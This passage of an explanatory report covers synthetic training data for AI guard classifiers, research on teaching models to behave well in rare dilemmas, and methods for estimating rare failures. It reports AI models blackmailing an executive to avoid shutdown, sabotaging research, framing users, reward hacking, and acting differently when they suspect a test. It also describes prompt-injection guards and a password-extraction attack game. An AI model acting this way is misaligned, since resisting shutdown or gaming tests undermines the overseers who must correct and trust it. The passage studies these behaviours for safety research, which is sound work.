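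Refusals can also leave the worst cases out of the data, because a model with ordinary safety training may write a mildly rude message but decline to write a credible threat. Generators without safety training reduce the problem, although Sharma and colleagues found that even these sometimes refuse. Any refusals left in the data under "harmful reply" are also mislabeled. Some of SingGuard's 74 models also failed to produce usable risky examples for certain risk types. Using many generators probably helps, since other models can supply the missing examples.

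Editing and generation also leave traces that a classifier can exploit. BERT could distinguish Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These traces did little harm in their data, because both the edited and the original reviews included positive and negative examples. They matter far more when all the harmful examples are synthetic and all the harmless ones are real, because a guard model can then score perfectly in training by detecting machine-written text.

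*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes such a dataset at the bank JPMorgan. The safe examples were real customer queries, and a model wrote all the unsafe ones. To make the unsafe examples more realistic, a second model tried to tell them from the real queries, and the generator's instructions changed in response to the reasons it gave. When the researchers let the second model's instructions change too, it drifted into judging which text was harmful instead of which was synthetic, since the same examples were both, so they had to keep its instructions fixed.

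The repeated rewriting improved results on real queries that people had labelled. For a guard against prompt injection, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries rose from 0.86 with a single round of generation to 0.92. For a guard against off-topic questions, it rose from 0.45 to 0.66. The single-round score of 0.45 was barely better than the roughly 0.44 that a program would have scored by calling every query on-topic.

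Editors who always change the same feature leave a subtler trace. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses cases where several features make a text positive or negative but the edits change only some of them. A classifier trained on such edits may learn to rely on the edited features and neglect the others. If the harmful request in every pair differs from its harmless twin by naming a victim, the guard may miss requests that are dangerous for other reasons.

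The evidence is stronger for stricter checking than for more generators. BARRED's comparison shows a large benefit from checking, whereas nobody has tested SingGuard with fewer models. Neither approach helps with harms that the rules leave out. The permitted list for Anthropic's chemical-weapons guard includes making fake IDs and creating ransomware, because other safeguards are supposed to handle those. SingGuard's researchers limited their rules to risks visible in a single message. By their count, these rules cover eight of the 17 threats to agents on a widely used list from OWASP, a software security organisation, and their generators had no instructions to write examples of the other nine.

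## Which examples teach an agent to behave well in rare dilemmas

An agent might learn that it is about to be replaced and that it has compromising emails about the person replacing it. To prepare it, a developer could write thousands of scenes much like this one, or teach something more general and hope that it carries over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on Anthropic's own models.

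### The gap in Claude 4's training

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in honeypots, staged scenarios that give a model the chance to misbehave. In the best-known one, an assistant that reads a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from every major developer, including Claude Opus 4, often blackmailed the executive. Anthropic later added scenarios in which the agent could sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for a crime.

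Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour. Its safety training might have rewarded such conduct by accident, its training in other skills might have had a harmful side effect, or its safety training might never have covered this kind of situation. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was chat without tools. When acting as an agent, the model seems to have reverted to behaviour learned in pretraining, its initial training on existing text, which includes plenty of science fiction about AI turning against people.

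In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name, though its sabotage rate as Claude was still high. Safety training may have changed how the model behaves as Claude without changing how it expects other AIs to behave.

Misbehaviour also fell during further reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training caused it. But that experiment used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is much weaker evidence against the second explanation, that training in skills such as coding caused the misbehaviour.

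### Near-copies of the test

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then used supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the agent resisted the temptation. This reduced average misbehaviour across the three honeypots from 22% to 15%, a small gain given that every example showed the right choice in a very similar situation. Selecting transcripts with the model that scored replies in Claude's reinforcement learning worked even less well, probably because that model was also poor at recognising good conduct in these situations.

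Next, the researchers changed how the agent explained itself. While generating the transcripts, they added a paragraph to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and they deleted it before training. The most effective version told the agent to act openly, oppose deception, voice objections to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. The agent resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts but said much more about why in the new set. In one new transcript, an agent that could falsify performance data noted that the measure was unfair and decided to document the problem and argue for a better measure.

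Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The assistant declines to choose a threshold for him, asks what went wrong when an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the measures that are easy to reverse.

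Three million tokens of such advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-copies. The pipeline has six steps:

1. The researchers divide Claude's constitution into sections. This is Anthropic's account of the character and priorities it wants Claude to have, and is separate from the lists of rules behind its classifiers.
2. A model invents scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes.
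3. Claude drafts the prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude reviews and rewrites the prompt, for example by removing background that a real user would not bother to type.
5. Claude writes a first response, with extra instructions that encourage it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude rereads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it better.

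The full pipeline cut the model's rate of misbehavior in honeypot runs from 22% to 1%. Without step 6, the rate fell only to 19%. Removing step 4 instead gave a rate of 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result.

Training on advice also changed the model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario. Before, it could describe blackmail as an ethical grey area and go ahead because its goal was important. Afterwards, it considered five options, noted that the company's leadership had properly approved the shutdown, and accepted the decision.

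The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one model simulates a wide range of situations for another. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment.

### Constitution documents and stories

In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers train a model on texts that a language model has written to resemble pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, rather than on the usual conversations. Kutasov and colleagues used it to teach the constitution. Claude proposed about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes, drafted documents for each, revised every draft against the constitution and scored the results. The researchers wanted some documents to be neutral or critical, as real commentary would be.

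The researchers also generated stories about AIs that behave well. The first experiment used 14 million tokens of fiction, none of it specifically about blackmail, and reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots. A later set of about 12,000 stories described the characters' thoughts as they set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They do not know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would be enough.

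Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Those figures cover only the blackmail scenario, so they cannot be compared with the fall from 22% to 1% across three honeypots. This method needs far more text, since the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, more than a hundred times the size of the advice dataset.

When the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, models trained on them recalled the constitution less accurately. One possible reason is that models learn facts mainly from documents during pretraining. A chat in which the assistant states facts new to the model might teach it that assistants make things up.

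A model can know the constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less, which they take as a sign that the models had partly absorbed its content. But models trained on more text tended to do better on all of these measures, so recall may not be what improved their behaviour. The models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

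### Unused tools and reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also modified harmlessness environments for reinforcement learning without changing the users' requests. They added descriptions of tools that the task didn't require and made the system prompts more varied and complex. Misbehaviour in the honeypots then fell faster during training. Their introduction calls the reduction substantial, but their detailed results describe a "small but significant" improvement in the rate of progress. Because they changed the tools and the system prompts together, either could be responsible.

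They also tested whether the benefits of the documents survive reinforcement learning. They gave the same harmlessness training to four versions of a small model, three of which had already trained on constitution documents. Those three kept their lead over the fourth throughout, so the methods seem to add to each other. However, this was a fairly easy test, because harmlessness training is unlikely to undo good behaviour, whereas training that rewards a model for finishing a task by any means could.

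### Do reasons generalise better than demonstrations?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good conduct when the example also explains why the conduct is right. The main comparisons look like this:

| Data | Extra instructions while writing | Responses rewritten | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | No | No | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies | Yes | No | 30 million | 3% |
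| Near-copies | Yes | No | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice | Yes | No | not reported | 19% |
| Advice | Yes | Yes | 3 million | 1% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for their view. Both sets use the same kind of scenario and show the agent resisting temptation, so something else in the responses must cause the difference. Dataset size doesn't explain it, since the results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

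But besides changing the reasons, the extra instructions may have made the responses longer, more cautious, or more willing to raise a problem with people. The responses written without them also contained some ethical reasoning, so this is a comparison of more reasoning with less. A cleaner experiment, which Kutasov and colleagues do not report, would take the good responses, delete only the explanations, and train a second model on what remained.

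In the fourth row, advice data that had not been rewritten did far worse than near-copies written with similar help, so the format alone explains little. Rewriting made the difference, and it could have improved the recommendations as much as the reasons behind them. The researchers don't mention rewriting the near-copies in the same way. The result that advice is 28 times as efficient therefore compares rewritten responses with unrewritten ones, and near-copies might have needed far fewer tokens with the same treatment. There would still be more reason to expect advice to generalise, because it is so unlike the test.

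An instruction to be ruthless normally makes the agent behave worse, but training on well-behaved responses reduced misbehaviour more when that instruction was left in the prompt. This suggests that the reasons given in the responses are not the only thing that matters. The model may be learning to behave well despite pressure, whatever those reasons are.

The model that writes the advice also matters. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave in the honeypots. A developer with a less suitable model might get worse data from the same six steps.

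Anthropic also wrote the constitution, the training data and the tests. The advice data didn't include the honeypots, but the researchers tried many versions of their datasets and judged them by honeypot scores, so some of the best version's advantage could be luck. The separate assessment only partly addresses this worry, because it is also Anthropic's. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post on a later Claude model, points out that graders from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

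### Evidence from outside Anthropic

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that training on conversations can improve behaviour well beyond their subject. The OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model outperformed another, trained with the same amount of computation, on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of harmful behaviour by agents. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating in other fields. The researchers used no synthetic documents. They did not compare examples with and without reasons, so the result supports generalisation from chat but not Anthropic's explanation of it.

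The evidence for training on documents is mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. When about 1% of the text described AIs that behaved well in high-stakes situations, the share of harmful choices on multiple-choice questions fell from 45% to 9%. The documents covered the same situations as those questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. Removing most existing text about AI helped less, lowering the rate on the first set of questions only from 45% to 31%. After ordinary fine-tuning, and with a prompt to behave well, the model trained on the extra documents still made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model.

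OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* then tried part of the same collection on a larger model. Researchers trained one copy of the model on roughly 340 million tokens of text about well-behaved AIs and another on a similar amount about badly behaved ones. They then trained both copies, and a third trained on neither set, on mathematics, coding and other reasoning. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the first copy did best and the second did worst. In agent tests, the three did not differ significantly on average.

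In the chat tests, both sets of documents, even the one about badly behaved AIs, generally helped or made no difference. Training on the subject at all may therefore matter more than training on good examples. Anthropic cannot rule this out for its own results because it compared training on its documents with training on none. Blackmail was one of two exceptions in the chat tests, where the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better than the other. OpenAI also left out safety training, which might have added to the documents' effect as it did in Anthropic's experiment.

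Documents that explain the developer's rules could work better than scenes of good conduct. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained models from the start of pretraining towards a persona that follows a constitution. On a multiple-choice test, these models more often chose the answer that complied with the constitution, especially on hard questions. The researchers wrote the test for their own constitution, so it shows less about unfamiliar dilemmas.

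*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Chloe Li and colleagues, uses synthetic documents to influence what a model learns from later training. Three of its five authors also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two are not fully independent. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that this method can make a model connect previously unrelated traits.

Jose and Stastny tested whether documents can also break a link a model has already formed. Models that learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, often start to misbehave in other ways. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. The researchers then trained it on coding problems whose tests it could cheat, hoping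 it would cheat without starting to misbehave more broadly.

The model still got worse after reading the documents, with misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading them. A short instruction during training that cheating was fine did prevent the wider misbehaviour. In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views shaped what the model learned, so documents may be better at creating associations than at removing them.

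This matters for Claude because its constitution is mostly new information, while the idea that a threatened AI turns on people is an old association. Jose and Stastny's model also passed belief tests much like the ones that suggest Claude absorbed its constitution, but passing them did not predict how the model would respond to later training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods prevent reward hacking.

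### When to train on the test scenario

If a model's only problem is that one particular jailbreak works, training it on examples of resisting that jailbreak is a reasonable repair. Kutasov and colleagues recommend training directly on the failing case for narrow faults like this, but they regard the honeypots as samples of a much broader failure.

Suppose there are 50 kinds of dilemma, an agent misbehaves in 20% of cases of each kind, and the test covers three of them. Training that fixes only those three reduces the measured rate to zero. The average over all 50 is still 18.8%, but the test can no longer reveal this. Guard models have a similar problem when benchmark items leak into their training data.

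Two of Anthropic's released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, trained on near-copies of the test scenarios. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 honeypot runs. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never trained on near-copies of the test. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the original test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, that score is weak evidence of good character because both had trained on scenarios so similar to the test.

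Anthropic suspects that safety training on situations similar to tests also made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to recognize when it was being tested. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, an early version of the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

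New scenarios from outside the company are more informative. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents through 35 simulated office jobs in which they encounter a threat to their goals and an improper way to respond. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of runs, and Sonnet 4.6, which did not train on near-copies, misbehaved in 0.2%. This matches what Anthropic's account predicts, and an OpenAI model judged the runs. But the two Claude models differ in many other ways, and the rate for OpenAI's models also fell, from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5.

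Published scenarios lose value over time, as fixed collections of attacks do. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario a few times on four recent models, and none of the models took the harmful action. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, misbehaved in 18.5% of runs on the newer scenarios in *AM-Bench*.

Keeping honeypots out of training does not fully solve evaluation awareness. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, but by the end of training the two did so at similar rates. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to consider the motives behind a user's request, as part of giving careful advice, also led it to consider that the request might be a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested, blackmail rose slightly in some cases, while sabotage and framing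 did not change. Because the honeypots provoke so much suspicion, Anthropic no longer uses them as its main evidence about the risk of such behavior.

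## Estimating rare, high-impact failures

A honeypot test can measure how often an agent blackmails someone once it has a motive and the means, but not how often it will have both. Developers want to know how often such failures happen in real use, yet the most damaging ones may be too rare to appear in any sample they can collect.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a model fails in a share $\theta$ of conversations, and a tester checks $n$ of them at random. The probability of finding no failures is $(1-\theta)^n$. If the tester finds none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $\theta$ that makes this probability 5%:

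$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A million conversations without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 in a million. If the true rate is one in 10 million, this bound is 30 times too high, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about ten failures daily.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that a sample with no failures cannot distinguish a failure probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. A service producing 100 million outputs a day would fail about once every 100 days at the higher probability and almost certainly never at the lower one.

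If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$. Replaying real conversations with a new model can forecast common failures, but sample size limits this method in the same way, and Williams and colleagues still consider traditional stress tests crucial for the rarest failures.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling deliberately picks more of the items that are likely to fail, then corrects for having done so. The estimated failure rate is

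$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, y_i.$$

$n$ is the number of sampled items, and $x_i$ is the $i$-th item. Its probability in real use is $p(x_i)$, and the tester's procedure picks it with probability $q(x_i)$. $y_i$ is 1 if the model fails on that item and 0 otherwise. If the tester picks a conversation 500 times as often as it occurs in real use, a failure in that conversation counts as 1/500 of a failure.

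Stratified sampling is a simpler version. The tester divides traffic into groups, takes a fixed number of samples from each, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of traffic.

Suppose requests to change a live payment system make up 0.1% of an agent's traffic, and the agent fails on one in 1,000 of them. These failures add $0.001 \times 0.001$, or one in a million, to the overall failure rate. A tester who samples 50,000 of these requests will find about 50 failures. If the tester also samples 50,000 requests from the rest of the traffic, payment requests make up half of the sample instead of 0.1%. Importance sampling therefore gives each payment failure a weight of $0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002$, and the estimate is again $50 \times 0.002 / 100{,}000$, or one in a million. A random sample of 100,000 requests would contain 0.1 payment failures on average.

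Now suppose the 50,000 samples from the rest of the traffic contain no failures. The estimate for the whole service is still one in a million, but the upper bound on the failure rate in the rest of the traffic is $3/50{,}000$, or 6 in 100,000, which is 60 times the estimate. The tester therefore knows little about failures outside the payment system, despite having measured those inside it quite precisely. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million samples without a failure.

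A procedure that rarely picks some type of failure can also produce very inaccurate estimates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose a failure occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, but the procedure picks one of those conversations only once in 10 million draws. A sample of 100,000 has a 99% chance of missing the failure. If the sample does contain one, that failure has a weight of 100 and adds one in 1,000 to the estimate, which is 100 times the true rate. The estimate is right on average, but a single run will almost never come close to the true rate.

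### Rare answers to a known prompt

The hardest term in the formula to supply is usually $p(x)$, because nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular message. But the probability of a particular answer to a known prompt is available, because a language model calculates a probability for each token it generates.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They make an unsafe version of a model by activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it runs, so that it is less likely to refuse. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampling procedure. To keep the weights from becoming too extreme, they can mix in the original model at each token or switch back to it after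 the first few tokens. Their estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

A model can have a small chance of giving a harmful answer to many different requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most probable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests.

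The estimates also depended heavily on how a request was worded. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests without trying to write jailbreaks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the worst of 25 paraphrases, it was 19%. Ordinary sampling of 10,000 answers cannot check the smallest estimates, but a few dozen answers would be enough to reveal a rate of 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt therefore does not reliably predict the risk when the same request is worded differently. The researchers leave modeling which prompts people naturally write to future work.

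*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe version. The method pauses generation at intervals and devotes more of the remaining samples to the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in a failure.

Wu and Hilton studied rare inputs instead, using very small models and artificial input distributions, such as random strings of Python code, for which they could calculate $p(x)$ exactly. Importance sampling did better than the other methods they tried, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it is at least as hard as searching for attacks. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the search often finds nothing for the rarest outputs, so the estimate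 is zero.

### What vehicle testers know

Crashes are rare per mile, so engineers who test automated vehicles have the same problem. They have made more progress with importance sampling because they can estimate how often each traffic situation occurs.

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) built a traffic simulation from recordings of human drivers on highways. Every second, each simulated car makes one of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration. The recordings show how often people choose each manoeuvre at given speeds and distances.

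For each manoeuvre by a nearby car, the program multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would cause a crash with the car under test. It then makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely, but only for the most dangerous nearby car and only at critical moments. Suppose a driver normally has a one in 10,000 chance of cutting in, and the program raises this to one in two. It then counts a resulting crash as $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ of a crash. If the program intervenes several times in a run, it multiplies these weights together.

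One of the two test cars crashed in 4.6% of runs in this altered traffic, compared with about one run in 6 million in normal simulated traffic. After weighting, the crash rate estimated from altered traffic agreed with the rate from normal traffic to within the precision of the test. Reaching that precision took 141 million runs in normal traffic and about 23,000 in altered traffic, roughly 6,000 times fewer. For the other car, altered traffic reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of about 500.

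The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes a later version of the method, published in *Nature*. The researchers drove real cars on test tracks among virtual traffic, and the method reduced the required test miles by 99.99%.

Open-ended language use lacks most of what makes this possible:

| What the method needs | Highway traffic | Conversations with an assistant |
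|---|---|---|
| The probability of each situation | Recorded frequencies of 33 manoeuvres | No complete list of possible messages, and most long ones never recur |
| A rough idea of which situations are dangerous | A simple driving model can predict many crashes | Small changes in wording can matter, and attackers look for surprises |
| A clear outcome | The cars collide or they do not | Someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful |

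Even for vehicles, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the traffic model matches real traffic. Altered traffic is mathematically guaranteed to give the right average crash rate for the simulation, but not for the road. The 2021 recordings covered only dry highways in daylight, and the tests left out perception errors, such as failing to see a car in heavy rain.

An agent with a few tools is closer to the highway case than a chatbot is. Its developer could count in the logs how often a command times out or a backup is missing, make those events more common in simulation, and weight the results to correct for the change. The users' requests could still be drawn at random from the logs. Feng and colleagues similarly alter a few critical manoeuvres and leave the rest of the traffic unchanged. The agent developer's estimate would cover only failures that the chosen events help to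 cause.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Another approach doesn't require the tester to observe a single failure. Even if no sampled answer is harmful, some prompts come closer to producing one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability $e$ that a prompt will elicit the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln e)$, which rises with $e$. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

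$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −1.5, meaning the chance of the behaviour is above 1.1%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.0, meaning it is above 6.6%. Each tenfold step in rarity adds 0.5 to the score. Extending the line, one prompt in 100,000 should score above 0, where the chance is above 37%. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts could therefore learn that a much larger deployment will probably include prompts on which the model often fails.

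Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across their wider tests of the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was about 50-fold, so some must have missed by far more. Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the average error was about 1.5-fold.

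The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and they did not test a change in the kind of prompt. They also note that deliberately searching for failures can find cases too rare ever to occur.

Later tests have given mixed results. Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a related method and accurately predicted the worst risk among unseen prompts. But they randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests into test and deployment sets, so nearly every request probably appeared in both, whereas real deployments contain requests that nobody thought to test.

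In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried Jones and colleagues' method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 2,050 others, only an eightfold extrapolation, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

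Their analysis suggests two reasons for this. If a dangerous kind of prompt appears in deployment but is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other prompts. Scores can also rise faster than a straight line as prompts become rarer. A different forecasting formula might correct the second problem, but no formula can recover information about a kind of prompt that is absent from the data and behaves differently from the rest.

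### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the formula. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one version of the training, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure on held-out prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method prevents this by using a prompt's score to adjust the model only when doing so would lower the score.

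The researchers tested it on a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training, and reduced the worst risk by about as much as ordinary training did. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding rare traps. Forecastability training reduced the error by a factor of 14, but training the agent to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. Forecastability training had a clear advantage in this experiment only after a further statistical correction to both forecasts.

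They also tested shifted data by taking the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families. Before training, this raised the squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training on the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of 58.7, close to the 60.6 without the shift. But because the shifted error started higher, it was still between four and five times as large as the unshifted error after training. The method also needs examples from the shifted deployment during training, which a developer would not have for attacks that don't exist yet.

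On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts at training ruined the models' replies. A gentler version of the training left the replies normal, reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 held-out sets.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password game scored only the first token of each reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model in none. This is good evidence that the training did more than delay the leaks. However, the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models have.

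### What an invented scenario can support

An invented scenario, including one that a model wrote from a list of rules, could support three claims about a failure: that it is possible, how likely it is in that scenario, and how often it will happen in real use. The first two do not require data on how often the scenario occurs, but the third does:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_s P(s)\, P(\text{failure} \mid s),$$

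where $s$ ranges over all the situations the system might meet.

One case of an agent blackmailing someone in a staged office shows that blackmail is possible. If it happens in 200 of 1,000 runs, the probability in that scenario is about 20%, provided that the agent doesn't behave differently because it suspects a test. The rate of blackmail from similar situations in real use would then be one in 5 million runs if those situations arise in one in a million, or one in 5 billion if they arise in one in a billion. Another 10,000 staged runs would make the 20% estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this thousandfold uncertainty.

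Averaging over thousands of generated scenarios has the same limitation, because the average depends on which scenarios the generator tends to write.

Developers can sometimes get part of the missing number from logs. Suppose an agent reads about its own replacement in one in 10,000 runs, and in one in 1,000 of those runs it also finds compromising information about the person responsible. If it then blackmails that person 20% of the time, the overall rate of blackmail is one in 50 million runs. A million logged runs would contain about 100 in which the agent reads about its replacement but, on average, only 0.1 in which it also finds the compromising information. The developer could estimate the first probability from these logs but would still have to guess the second.

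The frequency of a scenario in past use matters less for attacks, because an attacker can create the scenario on purpose.

### Weighting failures by severity

A rare failure can matter more than a common one if it does enough damage. The usual way to compare them is to multiply each failure's rate $\theta_j$ by a severity weight $s_j$ and add up the results:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_j \theta_j s_j.$$

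Suppose an assistant is rude in one in 1,000 conversations and gives useful help with a biological weapon in one in 10 million. If rudeness has a weight of 1, the weapons failure adds more to total expected harm only if its weight is above 10,000. Testing cannot determine whether the right weight is 1,000 or a billion. Some of the damage can be measured, such as money lost or people injured, but someone has to decide how to compare a death with a million annoyed users.

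Annotators' severity ratings don't solve this. On a scale from 0 to 100, a harm rated 100 would count only 100 times as much as one rated 1, but annotators probably don't mean the numbers that way.

Large weights also magnify uncertainty about the rate. If the weapons failure has a weight of a million and never appears in a million conversations, its upper bound of 3 in a million allows an expected harm of up to 3 per conversation. That is 3,000 times the contribution from rudeness, and it results from the sample size, since no failure was observed. Developers should therefore report rates, bounds and weights separately, so others can recalculate the total with different weights.

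In training, an example with a weight of 10,000 has about as much influence as 10,000 ordinary examples. If its label is wrong, the model will learn the mistake thoroughly. Capping the weights reduces this risk but gives the worst failures less influence than the developer thinks they deserve.

Judgement even affects which estimation method looks best. One common penalty for a wrong estimate $\hat{\theta}$ of a true rate $\theta$ is

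$$\frac{\theta}{\hat{\theta}} - \ln\frac{\theta}{\hat{\theta}} - 1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so Parulekar and Liu propose a version that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates. They compared their own method with an older one on three small language models. When the penalties were roughly symmetric, their method did better on two models and about equally well on the third. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer might prefer the older method for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but not for deciding where to send a few human reviewers.

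## Mixing the sources and updating the mix

Once a developer has logs, simulated runs, red-team cases and labels, it has to decide how much each should count in training. A common way to combine them is to minimise a weighted sum of losses:

$$L(m) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{y})\sim q_k}\left[\ell(m;x,\tilde{y})\right], \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

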